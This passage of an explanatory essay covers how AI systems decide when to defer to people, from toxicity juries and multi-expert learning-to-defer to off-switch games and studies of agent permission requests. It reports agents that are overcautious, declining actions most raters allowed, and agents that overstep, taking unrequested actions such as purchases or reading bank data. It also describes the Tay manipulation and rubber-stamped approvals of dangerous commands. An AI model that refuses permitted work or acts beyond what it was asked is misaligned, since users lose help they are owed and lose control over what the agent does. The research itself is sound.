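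Some of these reversals may have come from the difference between the models rather than the choice of jury. The ordinary classifier predicted average ratings less accurately than the jury model, even for juries that reflected the original pool of annotators. A fairer test of the choice of jury would run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with the original mix of annotators.

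Predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.81 for a version that used only their demographic groups and 0.90 for the ordinary classifier. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning individual habits. An operator who reserves seats by race or gender is using the weaker predictor, although users may find it easiest to accept as fair.

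Gordon and colleagues also warn that an operator could leave out the people a comment affects, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They add that a platform could use its jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. They recommend publishing the composition of every jury so that people can object to it, much as lawyers can challenge the removal of jurors in a US court. This would be better than relying on a dataset whose makeup nobody examined. But in court a judge rules on the challenge, whereas on a platform the operator who chose the jury would also rule on objections to it.

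### Equal deferral rates, different cases

Suppose p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a platform's comments. Person 1's and Person 2's thresholds each send 40% of them to a moderator, but they select entirely different comments. A report that gave only deferral rates would not show this difference.

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, uses an identity that separates how many cases two raters select from which ones. Let r_A and r_B be the shares that A and B select:

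share decided differently = |r_A − r_B| + 2 × min(share only A selects, share only B selects)

The first term is the least disagreement possible given the unequal deferral rates. The second is the extra disagreement from choosing different cases to defer. For Persons 1 and 2, the first term is zero and the second is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so they disagree on 80% of comments about whether to defer. Decisions based on the averaged threshold differ from Person 1's on 40% of comments. The difference in deferral rates accounts for 27 percentage points of this, and the other 13 come from selecting different comments.

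Lin applied the identity to depression screening, with language models as raters. Lin combined 11 models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 raters, and had them read interviews with 189 people. Among raters that ranked people reasonably well (AUROC of at least 0.70), two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of the people. Differences in how often the raters flagged people accounted for 38 of those 40 percentage points. The more lenient rater flagged nearly everyone the stricter one did, so most of the disagreement was about where to put the cut-off.

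Making every rater select the same number of people removes only part of the disagreement. When Lin did this, two raters still disagreed on 18% of the people, and 30% of each rater's selections were people the other had not selected. Matching the rates removed the first term of the identity and exposed differences in ranking that the unequal cut-offs had hidden. The raters were open models of modest size that answered without written reasoning, so stronger models may agree more. The arithmetic applies to any two deferral rules, whether they come from people or models.

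After adjusting the raters' cut-offs with 40 labelled cases, Lin also tried deferring everyone on whom fewer than 80% of the raters agreed. This deferred 47% of the people who had reported enough symptoms to screen positive, but only 21% of the others. Depending on what happens after deferral, the rule could bring careful attention to those who need it most or make them wait longest.

A single threshold can also make the system less fair in the cases it decides itself. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that abstained on the cases they were least confident about. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose less or fell. On a language inference dataset, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65%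 to 75% for the worst. On a dataset of celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose it gets 60 of a group's 100 cases right, including 25 of the 30 it is least sure about. If it abstains on those 30, it gets only 35 of the other 70 right, so its accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. One group that Jones and colleagues studied shows how this can happen. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube on the X-ray and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

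Training the model to do well on its worst group, instead of on average, greatly reduced the problem. Abstaining then helped every group, but the method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. Jones and colleagues grouped cases by their labels and misleading features, not by the values of the people who judged them. So their results are good evidence that one confidence threshold can work badly for some cases, but they don't show how often such a threshold overrides people in a minority.

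### How OpenAI handled split public views

OpenAI had to make several of these choices when it asked the public about its Model Spec for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of up to 20 prompts, which OpenAI chose because the ideal behaviour might be subjective. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

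OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the ranking model read the Spec, which may have raised the 80% agreement figure. The figure is also an average, so everyone may have disagreed with the Spec occasionally, or a smaller group may have disagreed with it most of the time.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that people shared. When views were split, it mostly left the question open and described disagreement within the crowd as a subject for future research. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the shared preferences into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to pass. The public could therefore propose a change if enough people agreed, but the company could veto it. This procedure favours the existing rules, so on a divisive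 question it favours people who already agree with them.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the veto, because participants judged single responses without weighing wider risks such as large-scale political persuasion or, for erotica, harm to children. The case for giving the public more say is also strong, since nobody checked with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in such public feedback to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

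A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at why people disagreed. It published the criteria participants had used to judge responses to 986 prompts. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and the researchers averaged the ratings. Averaging treats one person's 8 as equal to another's, and an average of zero could mean that nobody cares about a criterion or that half feel strongly for it and half strongly against it.

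Hitzig and colleagues released the full list of criteria and a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They say the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included one criterion that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary and another that it should include relevant Islamic context, but the short version included neither.

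In a later test, scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs of responses, but matched an individual's choice only slightly more than 60% of the time. A developer who used these scores to decide when to defer would therefore predict the crowd's preferences better than those of the person using the system. Participants ranked responses and rated criteria, but didn't rate how bad errors or interruptions would be, so a developer would have to supply those judgments to set a deferral threshold from these data.

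## Who answers when the system defers

When a system defers a contested comment, one person decides it. That decision closes the case but doesn't reduce the disagreement, so who decides can matter as much as where the threshold for deferring is set.

### Knowing more and having the right to choose

A person may be the right one to ask because they know something the system doesn't, or because they have the authority to choose. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the example of a shop dealing with a product the customer says is faulty. The shop can refund the customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back and assess it. A technician who examines the product will know better than any chatbot whether it works. If it does work, but the customer is upset and has been loyal for ten years,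 the examination won't settle whether to refund the money anyway. A manager has the authority to decide that, even without knowing anything about the product.

The two kinds of answer can go wrong in different ways. If the technician calls the product sound and it fails a second test, the technician was mistaken. The manager's decision may be unwise, unfair or based on false information, but no test of the product can refute it. It therefore makes sense to choose a technician by past accuracy. For a manager, it makes more sense to check that the shop has authorized them to decide, that they have the facts, and that they treat similar customers alike.

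Many deferrals call for both. A moderator may recognise a coded threat that the classifier missed, and may also decide on the platform's behalf about a joke that divides its users. The usual methods for choosing among several people measure only how often each person's answers match a reference label.

### How a system learns whom to ask

In learning to defer with several experts, the system learns to predict labels and learns a routing rule for who should answer each case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard loss. The loss is 1 when whoever answers, either the system or the chosen expert, gives a label that differs from the reference label.

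The best rule for this loss is to choose whichever of the system and the experts is most likely to match the reference. Suppose the system's most probable label has an 80% chance of matching the reference, and two experts have chances of 90% and 85% on this case. The system should ask the expert with 90%. If neither expert had a better chance than the system, it should answer by itself. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each question the system asks.

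A common method for training such a system treats the labels and the experts as rival options whose probabilities must add up to 1, and rewards every expert who was right. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with this method, adding experts shrinks the labels' probabilities and the gaps between them. Suppose "toxic" has a probability of 60% and "not toxic" 40%. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the method divides both by 1.8, giving 33% and 22%. With eight such experts it divides by 7.4, giving 8% and 5%, which the system can easily confuse. In a test on photographs, the whole system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% as the number of experts on dog breeds grew from 4 to 20, even though each new expert added knowledge.

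Liu and colleagues' remedy rewards only one correct expert per case, and the error fell slightly with it, from 42.1% to 41.3%. Montreuil and colleagues object that it lowers the scores of the other correct experts, which can stop the system from choosing a specialist it rarely needs. They instead give each expert a separate output, trained only on whether that expert matched the reference label. In their simulation of this problem, the system with separate outputs chose the specialist 99% of the time, and the one with Liu and colleagues' remedy never did.

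### Two equally careful experts

Better training can fix those faults, but even a perfectly trained system will exclude an expert who disagrees with the reference label on principle. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 comments are clear and 200 are contested, and that 70% of people call each contested comment toxic. The reference label is the majority's. Two equally careful moderators, Ana and Ben, each mislabel 5% of the clear comments. On the contested ones, Ana always agrees with the 70% and Ben always agrees with the 30%.

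| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference on clear comments | 95% | 95% |
| Matches the reference on contested comments | 100% | 0% |
| Matches the reference overall | 96% | 76% |
| Share of people who agree on contested comments | 70% | 30% |

Suppose the system predicts the majority label on contested comments 80% of the time. Ana matches the majority more often than that and Ben less often, so the routing rule sends all 200 contested comments to Ana. The developer can report 100% accuracy on them, although 30% of people would object to every decision. Ben's record looks like a careless worker's, and a platform that dismissed him for it would lose the only moderator who speaks for the minority.

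Keeping the votes doesn't help here. If the reference is the label of a randomly drawn annotator, Ana matches it 70% of the time, the system 62% and Ben 30%. Ana still gets every contested comment, because the rule assigns each one to whoever has the highest match rate. If the developer instead took the reference labels from a community in which most people think as Ben does, Ben would get all 200, even though neither moderator had changed their mind.

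Some methods would take even the clear comments away from Ben, although he is just as good as Ana on those. Bary and colleagues send a case to the person with the best past accuracy on the labels left in the prediction set. When there are only two labels and the set holds both, nothing has been ruled out, so the method compares overall accuracy and sends every such comment to Ana, who has 96% to Ben's 76%.

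Dang and colleagues' system occasionally picks an option at random, because it can only measure an expert's performance by consulting them. This would help an expert who had an unlucky start, but it can't help Ben, since each new case confirms that he departs from the reference. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that "expert reliability can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth". They count flagged content among the cases that have such a source, but that seems wrong for contested comments.

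A platform could reply that it wants the majority to prevail, which makes Ana the right person to ask. That policy is defensible, but it selects Ana because she votes with the majority, and calling her more accurate hides this.

### What accuracy means on CIFAR-10H

Experiments with real annotators mostly use questions that have a factual answer. Montreuil and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, the collection of small, blurry pictures. With five annotators to choose from, the system classified about half the pictures itself and matched the reference label on 96.0% of all pictures, compared with 88.9% for the classifier alone. Having 20 annotators instead of five made almost no difference (96.1%). A rival method that handed every picture to annotators reached 95.0%, so most of the gain came from asking people.

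Bary and colleagues reached 99.2% on the same collection by deferring 49% of the pictures to annotators. Their model scored 91.7% alone. The annotators averaged 94.9%, and the best one, picked in hindsight, scored just under 99%, so choosing a suitable person for each picture seems to help. However, the system learned about the annotators partly from simulated labels that Bary and colleagues generated from how often people had confused one category with another. It couldn't learn from these labels that an annotator was good at one kind of cat picture and bad at another.

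All these percentages measure agreement with a single label per picture. Each picture does show either a cat or a dog, so an annotator who matches the label more often is probably better at telling them apart, and the results are good evidence for deferring to people who know more. If the same calculation were done on toxicity labels, a high score could reflect good judgement about context or merely popular opinions.

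### Why an uncertain agent gains by asking

The best-known argument for deferring to a person's authority comes from a simple game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act without giving a person the chance to stop it, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The plan is worth U to the person, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to achieve the outcome worth most to the person, but it doesn't know U.

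Suppose U is +2 with a probability of 60% and −2 with a probability of 40%. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the robot asks, the person allows the plan only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. In general, the gain from asking over the better of the other two options is

gain = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

The left term is what asking adds compared with switching off, and the right term is the harm the person prevents compared with acting at once. In the example they are 1.2 and 0.8, and the gain is the smaller of the two, 0.8. The gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the plan could be either good or bad, and zero if the robot is sure of U.

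The argument holds only if the person chooses well. If the person makes the right choice with probability q, asking is worth 1.2q − 0.8(1 − q) = 2q − 0.8, which beats acting at once only if q is above 60%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, too much doubt is also a problem, because a very uncertain robot has a strong reason to ask but becomes too inefficient to be useful.

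People can also look unreliable when they have to choose between options they can't compare. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues show that people may choose differently each time, and suggest that this can happen because a person has several utility functions in mind. This inconsistency looks like poor judgement to the robot, which would then have less reason to ask about exactly the choices people find hard. The paper proposes letting people say that they can't compare the options.

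In this game, the person with authority also knows the most, because the robot lacks only knowledge of what that person wants. The argument is persuasive because the same person has both the authority and the knowledge, which is no longer true when a decision affects anyone else.

### Adding a second person

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work. Suppose Mia and Omar share a folder, and an agent that works for both considers deleting old drafts from it. Deletion is worth +1 to Mia, who wants a tidy folder, and −3 to Omar, who still needs the drafts. The agent asks Mia, and she agrees. Asking her therefore leads to an average value of (1 − 3) / 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from leaving the folder alone.

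Mia is rational, she knows what she wants, and the agent was right to be uncertain. But the premise that the person asked chooses according to the goal the agent is meant to serve is false. That goal is the average for both people, and Mia's answer shows only whether her own share is positive. KnowNo's guarantee relies on a similar premise, that the helper picks the correct action.

Asking Omar instead would prevent this harm but cause another. Suppose another job, such as renaming the files, is worth +3 to Mia and −1 to Omar, so it should go ahead.

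| Who decides | Average value of deleting | Average value of renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | −1 | +1 |
| Omar | 0 | 0 |
| One of them, chosen by coin toss | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Both must agree | 0 | 0 |
| Someone who weighs both interests | 0 | +1 |

Mia says yes to both jobs and Omar says no to both, so the agent can't tell which job is worth doing even after hearing from both. It would have to learn how strongly each of them feels about each job.

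Mia might also take Omar into account. She would refuse the deletion if she gave his loss more than a third of the weight she gave her own gain. Platforms expect roughly this of moderators, whom they ask to judge on behalf of everyone. The off-switch argument then works again, but it depends on the moderator's sense of duty and on whether they know what others stand to lose.

### One robot and many people

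In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of what they gain. They note that the game is no longer fully cooperative, because each person wants to steer the robot towards their own preferences.

With one person, the robot can watch what the person chooses and do the same. But Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, even if all of them are honest, a robot that learns only each person's favourite option can go on losing value for as long as it runs. For example, suppose two people prefer a strict moderation policy and a third prefers a lenient one. The robot can't tell from these choices which policy has the higher total value. Say the third person values lenient at 1 and strict at 0. If the other two each value strict at 0.55 and lenient at 0.45, lenient has the higher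 total, 1.9 against 1.1. If they each value strict at 1 and lenient at 0, strict has the higher total, 2 against 1.

People may also answer dishonestly. Fickinger and colleagues apply theorems by Allan Gibbard about procedures in which nobody can gain by misrepresenting what they want. If the answers have little direct effect on the people who give them, such a procedure must limit the result to two options, leave the choice to one person, or choose at random between procedures of these kinds. Letting a randomly chosen moderator decide is therefore safe from manipulation, and so is a majority vote on whether to leave or remove a comment. If voters can also choose to hide the comment behind a warning, some may do better by misreporting their views.

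People have less reason to mislead when their answers have consequences for themselves. In another 2020 paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues consider votes by three people on three options. When voters care only about the final result, a third of the possible sets of preferences give someone a reason to vote dishonestly. The share falls to a ninth if each voter also has to live with the option they named, and cares about that as much as about the result. The paper cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016, as a warning. In less than 24 hours, pranksters with little to lose taught it to make racist remarks. A platform that let any passing user settle its deferred cases would run the same risk.

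### A random reviewer, a panel, an appeal or a rule

Platforms have several ways to choose who answers. The table compares them on comments that 70% of reviewers would remove. It assumes that reviewers stick to their views and that every writer who can appeal does so.

| Who answers | Chance of removal | Chance that two such comments get different treatment | Reviews per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
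| Ana, every time | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| One random reviewer | 70% | 42% | 1 |
| Random panel of 3 | 78% | 34% | 3 |
| Random panel of 11 | 92% | 14% | 11 |
| Random reviewer, then another if the writer appeals | 49% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Written rule | 0% or 100% | 0% | None, if the system can apply it |

Choosing a reviewer at random gives the minority its share of the decisions and takes no more work than asking Ana. But the outcome then depends on who is chosen, so two people who post the same joke will get different treatment 42% of the time, and the one whose joke is removed can fairly ask why.

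A panel is more consistent than a single reviewer, but it achieves this by outvoting the minority, whose chance of prevailing falls from 30% with one reviewer to 8% with a panel of 11. If the question were factual and each reviewer had an independent 70% chance of being right, the same arithmetic would give the panel a 92% chance of being right. Panels are therefore much better at pooling knowledge than at settling a conflict of values. Under Yadav's costs, deferral is never worthwhile if it costs more than about 0.83. Three reviews at 0.5 each cost 1.5, so the cost rule would never justify even a panel of three.

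Appeals need fewer reviews because a case gets an extra review only when someone objects. They also let people supply missing facts, such as that the writer and the target are old friends. But the right to appeal favours whoever has it. If only the writer can appeal, and a second random reviewer decides afresh, both reviewers must choose removal, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Giving the target of a comment the same right would bring the figure back to 70%, but a target who never sees the comment can't appeal.

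A written rule settles a whole class of comments, for instance by allowing members of a group to use a reclaimed slur among themselves. Identical comments then get the same treatment, and people can read the rule and argue about it. If writing the rule takes as much work as reviewing 500 comments, and it covers 200 of every 1,000 comments, it will have saved that much work after 2,500 comments. However, the people who disagree with the rule lose on every comment it covers. The platform also still needs a fair way to combine people's preferences, and has to use it before any comment arrives.

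The rule would also change what a moderator's accuracy means. Whether a comment breaks the rule is mostly a question of knowledge, and the reference label can be what the rule requires. Ben could think the rule mistaken but still apply it faithfully and match the reference label as often as Ana, so there would be no reason to route comments away from him.

A rule therefore seems the best remedy for contested cases that recur, with appeals allowed when the system missed relevant facts. Rare cases don't justify the work of writing a rule, and nobody can write one for a case they haven't foreseen. A randomly chosen reviewer suits rare and unforeseen cases better than the most "accurate" expert, at least when the dispute is about values, because then the same people don't lose every time.

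## Agents that ask permission: what has been measured

An agent that sends messages, edits files or spends money usually works for one person, who can answer its questions and has the right to decide. The agent still needs a rule for when to ask. Developers can tune that rule on labels from other people or on the user's past approvals, and several 2026 studies show how reliable each source is.

### Three students and 156 scenarios

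DelegationBench has 156 scenarios, each consisting of an instruction, some context and one proposed action, such as moving a file to the trash. To label them, Pochampally asked three computer science students who hadn't helped design the scenarios whether the agent should act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The students all agreed on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and each chose a different response on the other seven. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 on which of the four responses it should choose.

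Pochampally then gave each of ten models every scenario five times. The table shows how often four of them, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, chose the same response as each student.

| Model | Student A | Student B | Student C | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 65.4% | 57.3% | 78.8% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.4% | 52.7% | 77.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 45.8% | 64.9% | 58.1% |
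| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.5% | 39.2% | 59.2% | 50.6% |

Changing the reference from student B to student C raises Claude Sonnet 5's score by 25.3 points (before rounding), although the model's answers are the same. The ranking of the models hardly changes, with a rank correlation of at least 0.83 between any two students' rankings (1 means the same order). A developer can therefore use these scores with some confidence to choose between models, but not to promise that an agent is correct in 90% of cases, because that promise depends on the level of the score.

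All ten models matched the majority less often on the split scenarios than on the unanimous ones. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreement was 83.5% on the unanimous scenarios and 62.0% on the split ones. But the models were just as consistent on the split scenarios. On average, they gave the same answer all five times on 78% of the unanimous scenarios and 81% of the split ones. A system that deferred only when a model's answer varied would therefore miss most of the scenarios that divided the students.

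Some of the students' labels look like mistakes. Twelve scenarios, including the one with two reports of the same name, leave out a fact that the agent needs. The models requested the fact in all 600 runs. Most students did so in only eight of the twelve scenarios, and in three others most told the agent to act. They may have overlooked that the fact was missing, or assumed that the agent could supply it.

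Three students are enough to show that competent people disagree about such actions, but too few to show how users in general would vote. If half of all users wanted an agent to act, three users picked at random would still be unanimous a quarter of the time, so some of the 79 unanimous scenarios may be contested. The students also weren't picked at random. They share a field of study and experience with AI, and an accountant or a retired teacher might judge the actions differently. Because the scenarios are invented, the labels can't be checked against a real user's wishes.

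### Actions the user didn't request

Most of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 pm. In the first version the user asked for the move, and in the second the user only asked the agent to review the calendar and report any conflicts.

Twelve pairs of cases test this difference between requested and unrequested actions. When the user hadn't requested the action, the rate at which each model acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The students' votes to act fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and a majority still wanted the agent to act in eight of the twelve unrequested cases. In one of these, the calendar case, most students would have let the agent move the meeting, but all ten models held back.

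This change was modest, and most of it does not show in the majority labels. Ten of the 36 votes on whether to act changed, but the majority favoured acting in nine of the requested cases and eight of the unrequested ones. Seven of the ten changed votes came from one student, and another student's total changed by only one, so replacing one panel member could have made the effect much larger or smaller.

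The models are too cautious if the majority is the reference, but the cost rule gives more support to their caution. Suppose the votes matched users' wishes, so that 47% of users would mind if the agent acted without asking. Acting would then be better on average than asking only if a question were more than 47% as bad for users as an unwanted action. For a meeting that involves other people, a short question is probably much less bad than that. The agent should then ask, even though most people would have told it to go ahead.

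Pochampally also counted how often each model's rate of acting moved in the direction that the pair was designed to test. Depending on the model, this happened in 46% to 71% of all 48 pairs, which also vary the stakes, whether the action can be undone and whether other people will see it. The students' votes moved in the expected direction in only 20 pairs (42%). Ties are common with three votes per scenario, so this doesn't show that the students were insensitive to these differences. Still, the count compares models with the designer's expectations, which the students didn't always share.

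The pairs are still useful because a rule can have high overall agreement without depending on what matters. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule requests information if it finds one of 15 phrases, asks permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It matched the majority label 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only nine pairs.

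### Judging an action and taking it

In the main test, models judged an action that someone else proposed. Pochampally also turned 48 scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with 15 simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action, but they could stop and ask the user at any point.

| Model | Asked permission when judging | Ended with a question when acting |
|---|---|---|
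| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

All ten models asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked the most when judging and the second least when acting, so a developer who used the judging test to choose a cautious agent could end up with one of the least cautious.

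The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. For example, the main test's instructions mention permission and the tasks don't. Probably little of the drop came from models choosing milder actions that needed no permission, since two reviewers checked 200 of the tool calls and judged that about 95% carried out the intended action.

Inability to follow rules is also an unlikely cause. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy, each model's accuracy, averaged over cases where it should act and cases where it should ask, was 97% to 100%. The models have difficulty when nobody has written down what the agent may do. A threshold or coverage guarantee calibrated on judgements may then not hold once the agent starts using tools.

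Asking doesn't always settle what the agent may do, either. Pochampally answered 227 of the agents' questions with a fixed "yes, go ahead". Of these, 120 asked only for permission, and the agent then acted 97.5% of the time. The other 107 offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed permission with a request for facts. A log that recorded only the "yes" would not show what the user had agreed to.

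### How much people want to hand over

A larger survey gives a better idea of how widely users vary. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. Each person rated one random scenario from each of nine areas of life, ranging from travel to mental health, which gave 2,601 answers across 45 scenarios.

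| Amount of the task | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

In personal finance, people wanted the agent to do nothing in 18.7% of answers and to do everything in almost as many, 17.0%. Mental health was more lopsided, with 31.8% for nothing and 10.0% for everything. Some of this spread comes from differences between the five scenarios in each area. Each scenario received only about 58 ratings, so the survey can't measure precisely how people divide on any one task.

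Trust in the agent for the specific task was the strongest predictor of delegation. Each extra point on the five-point trust scale was associated with about half a point more delegation. Income, political orientation and general attitude to AI were not significantly associated with delegation after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for other factors, so a default based on such traits would serve many people badly. Trust may not explain much, though, because trusting an agent with a task and wanting it to do the task are nearly the same attitude.

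Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy". One respondent wanted the agent to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for the person. The true share is probably higher, because the question asked how the AI should do the task rather than who should approve it. Even for people who want this arrangement, a developer would have to decide which changes are major. Most respondents were confident AI users, and they were answering about hypothetical agents.

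In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied people who work in software, who deal with real permission requests. They interviewed 18 and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, and 56.1% would never give it administrator access. Views on deletion were more divided, with 69.2% less willing to allow it and 23.4% unwilling to ever allow it.

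They also differed over how often an agent should ask. About a fifth (20.6%) approved requests by default, while 22.4% refused to give blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time. Any single default would suit one of these groups much better than the other. Salerno and colleagues recruited people through contacts and social media, so these shares may not hold for the whole profession.

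### People who wrote "ask me" and then said yes

Yan (2026) tested letting users write their own rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying $12 of travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions.

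One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved each action | Model screened actions | Wrote own rules |
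|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All unrequested actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The people who had written the rules therefore made most of the decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 more unrequested actions went ahead automatically.

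Even when every blocked action is counted as a refusal, as in the last row of the table, 60.4% of the unrequested actions went ahead. That row corrects for a possible selection effect in the high approval rate, since people who wrote "never" blocked actions without being asked, which left more permissive people to answer the questions. Yan's experiment can't show why so many actions went ahead. People who had chosen "ask" may have felt that the rule was already protecting them, or writing rules may have made the agent seem more trustworthy. Yan also put some later recruits straight into the group that wrote rules instead of assigning them at random, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

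Before the simulated day, participants had said what they wanted an agent to do in similar situations. In 56 cases, the agent later asked about an unrequested action of a kind for which the participant had answered "never". Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases, so their two answers give different reference labels for what the user wants. The earlier answer may reflect calmer thought, but the later one was about a particular purchase with a stated price. A developer who calibrates an agent to one user still has to choose which answer to use.

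Approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake. When the agent asked about every action, 88.2% of people let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many of them probably thought it was a good idea, like the students who would have moved the meeting. Public posts about the trip are harder to explain this way. They were approved by 20.6% of people who decided on every action and 48.4% of people who were asked under their own rules. Neither group had anything real at stake, so both may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own money and accounts.

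### What an approval is evidence of

Records from a product in daily use avoid that problem. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands. By default, it originally asked for approval before each of these actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

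Anthropic sees this as a gradual growth of trust, but says some people may have been adjusting the settings to suit them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Someone who plans to use an agent that much has more reason to avoid its questions. Comparing each person's early and late sessions would show how much they had changed.

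Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, users were approving 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they wanted those actions, because a high rate can come from careful people reviewing harmless commands or from careless people clicking approve. Suppose a user would, after thinking about it, refuse one command in 100. A perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.0% of commands, and one who catches only 13.6% of the bad ones would approve 99.9%, so the approval rate hardly distinguishes them.

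The 13.6% comes from a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is good evidence of habit, because people's views on dangerous commands are unlikely to change within a session. Part of the difference may, however, come from fast clickers being more likely to reach 50 requests. The exact figures also may not hold in ordinary use, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose.

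Salerno and colleagues' survey fits this result. Of the respondents, 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time, and one interviewee recalled that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

If a developer calibrated an agent using Claude Code's approvals as reference labels, an agent that never asked would count as correct 97% of the time, enough to meet a 95% target. As users grew tired and approved more, the agent's score would improve, even though it would be no better at doing what they wanted.

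Approvals are still some evidence of what users want, however. When Claude Code presents a plan for a larger piece of work, users reject 39% of the plans. Since they do object to some requests, many of their quick approvals may reflect real indifference to routine commands. Someone who has approved 200 test runs probably doesn't mind the next one, but those approvals are little evidence of whether they would let the agent delete a database. Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose a narrow rule, such as one for messages to a particular person, and asking the user to confirm it. The confirmation would be better evidence than the 200 clicks, provided the agent asked for it rarely enough to get the user's attention.

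### Whose judgement the default encodes

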